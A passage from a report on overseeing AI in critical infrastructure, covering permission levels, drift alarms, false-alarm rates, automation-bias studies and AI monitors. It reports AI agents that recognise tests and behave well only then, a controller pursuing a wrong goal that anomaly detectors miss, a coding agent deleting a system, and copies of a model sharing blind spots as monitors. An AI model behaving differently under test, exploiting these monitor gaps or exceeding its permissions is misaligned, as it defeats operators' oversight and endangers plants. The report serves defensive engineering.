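The group calls the person who makes the final decision the "command broker". It requires a command broker at the highest level and, for generative AI, at the medium level too, so a language model could act alone only on the least important systems.

The main argument is that engineers can't verify a language model by the methods they use for safety equipment, because it may respond differently to the same input. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* treats other machine learning as deterministic (the same input always gives the same output) and therefore testable.

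This rule is simple enough for a utility to write into a contract and for an inspector to check, but determinism is a poor indicator of safety. The voltage controller scored on losses could be perfectly deterministic and recommend 105 every time. It would pass a consistency test, and the rule would permit it even in the most important systems. Engineers can also remove most of the randomness from a language model's output, which makes its answers repeatable but doesn't make them correct.

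The criterion is also weak under the malfunction framing. Adelard's study found that a trained network can fail on an input that closely resembles ones it handled correctly. Repeatable output therefore doesn't make a network fully testable. The briefing adds that machine-learning systems can keep learning and adjusting in use. Test results for a controller that does this describe it only as it was when tested.

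A contributor to Energy Central, an industry forum, asks how anyone could know in advance whether an agent that can cut power to a line might take a rogue action. Nobody can yet predict this reliably, for language models or for other trained controllers, so it makes more sense to base permissions on the worst an AI could do with them than on the type of AI.

An older idea in the same briefing is more useful. Engineers who installed complex digital controls in certain very high-impact systems surrounded them with a simple logic device that they could test completely. For example, if the device that guards the substation's transformer works in half-point steps from 95 to 105, it has 21 possible readings and 21 possible requests, or 441 combinations. A technician could test them all in a day, and the results would remain valid when the company replaced the AI.

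*SAFERai.power*, from EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, also describes four levels of authority: advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. Safeguards become stronger as the possible consequences and the AI's power to write settings increase. This is a better basis than determinism, but EPRI doesn't plan to release the full toolkit until 2028, and utilities are already giving AI access.

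### What narrow permissions cost

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much narrow permissions reduce the performance of a grid or plant. Google accepted smaller energy savings when it confined its cooling AI to a narrow range, but didn't say how much smaller.

In the voltage example, suppose the lines lose 5,000 megawatt-hours a year at 103. Allowing the AI to raise the voltage to 105 would save about 190 megawatt-hours a year, worth around $11,000 at $60 per megawatt-hour. A single afternoon of damage to customers' equipment could easily cost more.

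Limits on speed can do more harm, because they can delay recovery from a fault. If a fault suddenly lowers the voltage from 100 to 96, an AI that may move it half a point every 15 minutes needs two hours to restore it. The company could instead allow fast changes towards 100 and only slow ones away from it, using the separate voltmeter to check the direction. This would let the AI restore the voltage quickly after a fault while still preventing it from causing an emergency quickly.

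The AI chooses 96 settings a day, so an operator who spends two minutes approving each one would need more than three hours. The company would do better to require approval only for changes outside the usual range. In some cases no person could act quickly enough, and CISA warns that AI too may not meet the strict timing that some equipment needs. An automatic check by a nearby device takes very little time, but sending each request to a distant data centre may take too long for a protective relay.

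These drawbacks also create pressure to widen permissions. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example of a purchasing agent, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and an attacker later uses that access to approve payments. The suppliers' briefing describes a fictional future in which grid operators gradually come to rely on AI tools and then let them control circuit breakers, because the tools have proved faster and less prone to error.

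For the reasons given earlier, a good record on ordinary days is a weak reason to take such a step. When operators need to give an AI more access for a particular job, they can set the extra access to expire automatically. The directorate recommends expiry timers when one agent delegates authority to another, and they would also suit a company that widens its voltage limits for a week of repairs. Someone would then have to renew the wider limits to keep them, whereas without a timer they could stay in place because nobody remembered to restore the old settings.

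## Monitoring and human supervision

An AI can do harm even with commands its permissions allow, so owners also monitor what it does. Software compares its behaviour with a normal range, and people can step in. These methods work well when something breaks, but they can miss a wrong goal that the AI has pursued from the start.

### Known good ranges and drift

CISA and its partners advise owners to list every AI component and whatever depends on it, record its inputs and outputs, and define a known good state. Staff can then tell when the AI needs maintenance or should be restored from a backup. For an AI that predicts maintenance needs, the agencies suggest statistical process control, a method that raises an alarm when a value falls too far outside its usual range.

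Suppose a utility forecasts the next day's load with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 per cent. A common rule raises an alarm when an error exceeds three standard deviations, here 6 per cent. If the errors follow a bell curve, the rule raises a false alarm about once in 370 days. It detects a broken data feed almost at once but is slow to detect *drift*, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions move away from the training data. If new data centres leave the forecasts 2 per cent too low on average, the rule raises an alarm only about one day in 44.

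A running total catches drift sooner. Each day, the software calculates

S = max(0, yesterday's S + error − 1)

where the error is the percentage by which the forecast was too low, and it raises an alarm when S passes 10. On ordinary days the subtraction keeps S near zero. With an average error of 2, S grows by about 1 a day and triggers the alarm after about ten days. A second total does the same for forecasts that are too high. Together they give a false alarm about once in 465 days, so the earlier warning doesn't cost the utility any extra false alarms.

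The utility also needs a threshold for returning to its old forecasting method. If that method has a typical error of 3 per cent, the AI stops being worthwhile when

√(2² + b²) > 3

where b is the AI's average error. That happens once b passes about 2.2 per cent. It is better to settle this figure beforehand than during a heatwave.

### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that looks accurate can still be wrong most of the times it raises an alarm, which is why CISA wants owners to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose the heater's AI sends a command every minute, or about 10,000 a week, and one in 1,000 is faulty. The monitor flags 95 per cent of the faulty commands and only 1 per cent of the sound ones. The share of its alarms that are real is

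pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of commands that are faulty, d is the chance of flagging a faulty command and f is the chance of flagging a sound one.

| Faulty commands | Real alarms a week | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 99 | 51 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | 100 | 91 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 99 per cent |

As the AI becomes more reliable, an alarm is therefore less likely to signal a real problem. In the middle row, operators face about 14 false alarms a day, and someone who has just checked ten alarms and found nothing has a fairly good reason to check the next one less carefully. This alert fatigue is one reason the operator in Thapa and colleagues' grid example accepts an unsafe recommendation.

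Engineers can reduce false alarms by setting the monitor to raise an alarm only after two flagged commands in a row. This delays a real alarm by a minute and, if false alarms are independent, cuts them from 100 a week to about one. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because an unusual but harmless condition, such as a start-up, can cause flags for many minutes. The monitor would also miss a harmful command that the AI sent only once.

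### Adelard's three kinds of monitor

Adelard's study of AI in nuclear plants describes a fuller arrangement. Its three kinds of monitor would apply to the heater roughly as follows.

| Monitor | Question at the heater | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment monitor: checks the AI's inputs | Does this type of oil resemble the oils in the training data? | Software that detects unfamiliar inputs depends on the same training data as the AI |
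| Health monitor: checks the AI's internal state | How confident is the model in its prediction? | The confidence figure usually comes from the AI itself and is not a true probability |
| Behaviour monitor: checks the AI's outputs | Is the fuel command within fixed bounds? | Tight bounds give up some of the benefit of using AI |

Adelard advises owners not to rely heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs, because the methods are still immature. Owners can sometimes change the surroundings instead, for example by installing lights so that a camera-based system never has to interpret a dark image. Health monitors have a similar weakness. The cooling controller that Luo and colleagues tested rejected actions when the outputs of its ten neural networks differed too much, but networks trained on the same records can all give the same wrong answer.

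Normal operation should stay within both a safe region, where the plant does no harm, and an effective region, where the supplier's specifications and tests indicate that the AI does its job. The monitors should step in when the system leaves either one. As with CISA's safety threshold, they will catch the throughput-seeking heater controller leaving the safe region only if engineers include tube temperature when they define that region.

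Conventional software can also check an AI's proposal before anyone uses it. A grid operator might run each switching plan through a simulation of the power flows and discard any that overload a line. This works when checking an answer is easier than finding one, and it lets the AI fail quite often without causing harm. The simulation protects only against harms it models, whatever caused the bad plan.

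### What operators need in order to diagnose a fault

Adelard expects the AI to hand over control to a person in most cases, because owners tend to use AI for work that no conventional system can fully take over. That person has to notice the problem and bring the system to a safe state in time, like the safety driver in a self-driving car.

Adelard divides this work into stages. An operator first suspects that something is wrong, often because of experience with the plant. The operator or a colleague then establishes whether there is an error, looks for the cause, stops the harm and corrects the error. Stopping the harm is separate from correcting the error. Switching the heater to its fallback controller stops the overheating, but the AI will probably overheat the tubes again when it returns to service.

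Current AI systems can't meaningfully explain their outputs, so they give operators little help in finding the cause of a problem. Adelard wants operators to have logs, access to the data behind a result, and a way to return to a version they trust. Operators also need to be able to do the AI's task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. An AI that reaches its goal in an unusual way can look as if it has failed, and an operator who can't do the task has little basis for telling the difference.

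### Experiments on automation bias and reaction times

The clearest measurements of automation bias come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

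| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists made about three times as many errors when the suggestion was wrong. The earlier heater calculation used a 0.1 chance that operators would fail to respond to an alarm. If false reassurance from the AI had a similar effect, that chance would rise to about 0.3. This is only a rough guide, because reading mammograms is quite different from running a heater.

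People can rely too heavily on software both when it gives bad advice and when it gives no warning. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants acted on incorrect alerts and missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged. Harder tasks and interruptions made no difference. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, so removing the software would also have done harm. The paper also reports that attempts to reduce over-reliance, including encouraging people to check the software, had produced little success, so telling people to stay alert is unlikely to be much of a safeguard.

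Experiments in simulated control rooms show that better displays and advice can help, though not always by making people faster. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes. Those with a system that prioritised alarms made fewer errors than those without (p = 0.034; chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 per cent of the time). But the two groups' reaction times did not differ significantly in any of the three scenarios (p = 0.14, 0.48 and 0.64), and the group with prioritised alarms adjusted the cooling less accurately.

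Decision support did save time in a nuclear experiment that Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. When 32 graduate students used software to identify the right procedure for abnormal conditions, errors and decision time both fell by 25 per cent. In the earlier example of an overheating heater, operators took 10 minutes to confirm an alarm and decide what to do, which left a margin of 4 minutes. A 25 per cent saving would increase that margin to 6.5 minutes. In Abbas and colleagues' own experiment, with 47 participants in a simulated chemical plant, AI support reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation.

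These benefits depend on the advice being right. An owner who relies on operators to catch the AI's errors needs to know how well operators perform when the AI is wrong, and the mammogram results are discouraging.

### When the wrong goal looks normal

According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and the pursuit of "an unsanctioned strategy". The usual methods are much better at detecting the first two.

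An anomaly detector learns what is normal from past data. Suppose engineers train one on the AI's first three months at the heater. The AI is scored on throughput and holds the fuel valve at about 75 per cent during that time. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the detector accepts anything from 69 to 81 per cent. The harmful 75 per cent setting raises no alarm, but a technician who moved the valve to the safe 60 per cent would set one off. The drift calculation would not detect the problem either, because the AI's behaviour is not changing. The detector would also miss a thermometer that was already faulty during those three months.

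Engineers could instead take the normal range from the old controller. If that controller kept the valve between 54 and 66 per cent, the AI would trigger an alarm on its first day. But the alarm would show only that the AI's commands differed from the old controller's, and the owner bought the AI to run the heater differently. Someone might well decide that the old range was out of date. That decision would sometimes be right, as it was for the unfamiliar valve movements at ENEOS Materials.

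The problem can also develop slowly if engineers update the detector to reduce false alarms. If the detector relearns the normal range every month and the valve opens by one more percentage point each month, the setting can move from 60 to 75 per cent in 15 months without an alarm. Gradual fouling of the tubes could cause this drift as easily as a flawed score could. Engineers can guard against it by also comparing the setting with the original range.

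### Tests that a system can recognise

Testing tells an owner less if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Of 600 tests without a failure, only 60 then show how it would behave in service. Under the earlier rule for clean tests, the owner can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure probability is below 5 per cent, instead of 0.5 per cent. If r is the share of tests that the agent recognises and n is the number of tests, the limit is

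3 / (n(1 − r))

which grows rapidly as r approaches 1. Developers can only estimate r, for example by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. The problem mainly concerns language-model agents, since a simple load forecaster gives the same output for the same data whether or not anyone is testing it.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported from AISI's own testing that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. Owners therefore have good reason to put more weight on evidence collected in service, especially from continuous measurements, because these leave no separate test period for an agent to recognise.

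### Measurements the AI does not supply

For AI that changes control logic, CISA suggests using other sensors to decide when to bring in a person. At the heater, engineers could compare the reported rise in oil temperature with the rise they would expect from the fuel and oil meter readings. They could also fit separate thermometers to the metal of the tubes. The table uses the figures from the earlier comparison of limits, in which oil enters at 250°C.

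| Situation | Expected rise in oil temperature | Rise reported to the AI | Tube metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 120°C | 120°C | Normal |
| Thermometer reads 30 degrees low | 150°C | 120°C | Too hot |
| AI maximises throughput | 120°C | 120°C | Too hot |

In the second row, a fifth of the expected heat is missing, which suggests a faulty instrument, though the fuel meter might be at fault. In the third row, all the expected heat is accounted for, and only the metal thermometers show that anything is wrong. Comparison with the meters can help engineers find the cause, but it can't replace the metal thermometers.

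Some physical results take much longer to appear. Inspectors might measure the thickness of the tube walls only when the heater is shut down for maintenance, and by then the AI could have done months of damage. Faster checks on commands and temperatures can limit that damage, while the inspection can reveal harm that those checks miss because nobody anticipated it. Similarly, a trading firm can compare an algorithm's reported positions with its broker's records while the regulator monitors the market.

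### Logs and reviewers

A log that the AI can't edit lets people reconstruct what happened whether the AI crashed, made a mistake or gave a misleading account. It should include what the AI read as well as what it did, since the heater's valve commands alone would not reveal the cause.

CISA recommends logging the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. This matters when an agent works with an engineer's permissions, as Amazon's coding agent did. If the agent and the engineer shared an identity, an investigator might be unable to tell which had deleted a system.

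People also need enough time to review what the monitors flag. At 20 minutes each, 14 false alarms a day would take up nearly five hours of a reviewer's time. Adelard warns that some organisations add a person mainly as a "liability sink", someone to blame for errors they could not realistically have caught. Where an AI acts too fast for anyone to approve each decision, people may only be able to study trends and logs afterwards, which can reveal a steady bias but can't stop a sudden accident.

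Reviewers must also have the authority to refuse the AI's recommendations. Adelard wants operators to challenge the system whenever they think it necessary, even if the investigation finds no fault. They are unlikely to do so if managers count every such challenge as lost production. Owners could mix known bad recommendations into simulator sessions and record how many the operators accept. If operators accept 30 out of 100, the owner should use at least 0.3 instead of 0.1 as their failure rate in any scenario where the AI gives bad advice.

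### Using a second AI as the monitor

People can't check everything a busy agent does. Taylor and colleagues report that it is now common to use a language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Adelard likewise thinks that only another AI may be able to monitor some complex systems, though the monitoring AI could be simpler and easier to explain.

A second AI is more useful as a monitor if it makes different mistakes from the agent it monitors. Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's commands is harmful. An independent monitor that misses one in ten harmful commands would leave one command in 10,000 both harmful and undetected. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and misses eight in ten, that rises to eight in 10,000.

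Two copies of a model have learned from the same data in the same way, so an input that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Using one copy to check another, like averaging several outputs, helps much more with random errors than with consistent ones. At the heater, the second copy would accept the same false temperature reading, or approve the 75 per cent setting if both copies had learned to maximise throughput.

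Training the second model on the same data in a different order, or on a different part of the data, may make the two models somewhat less alike. Adelard cautions that the effect is unpredictable and that engineers would have to test each version separately. This approach would not help if the requirements were incomplete or the training data was wrong, because both versions would inherit the error. A model from another supplier is a better choice, but it could still rely on the same altered manual or false reading. Thapa and colleagues point out that shared models and data sources can expose otherwise independent organisations to the same failure, so a common-cause failure may affect several utilities at once.

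An AI monitor is probably most useful for choosing which actions people should look at first, while simple devices still enforce the physical limits. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the actions the monitor did not flag. If 1 per cent of those are harmful, a reviewer who reads 50 a week has about a 40 per cent chance of finding one in the first week and an 87 per cent chance within four weeks. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, the chance within four weeks is 2 per cent, and the owner is more likely to learn of the problem from the thermometers on the tubes.
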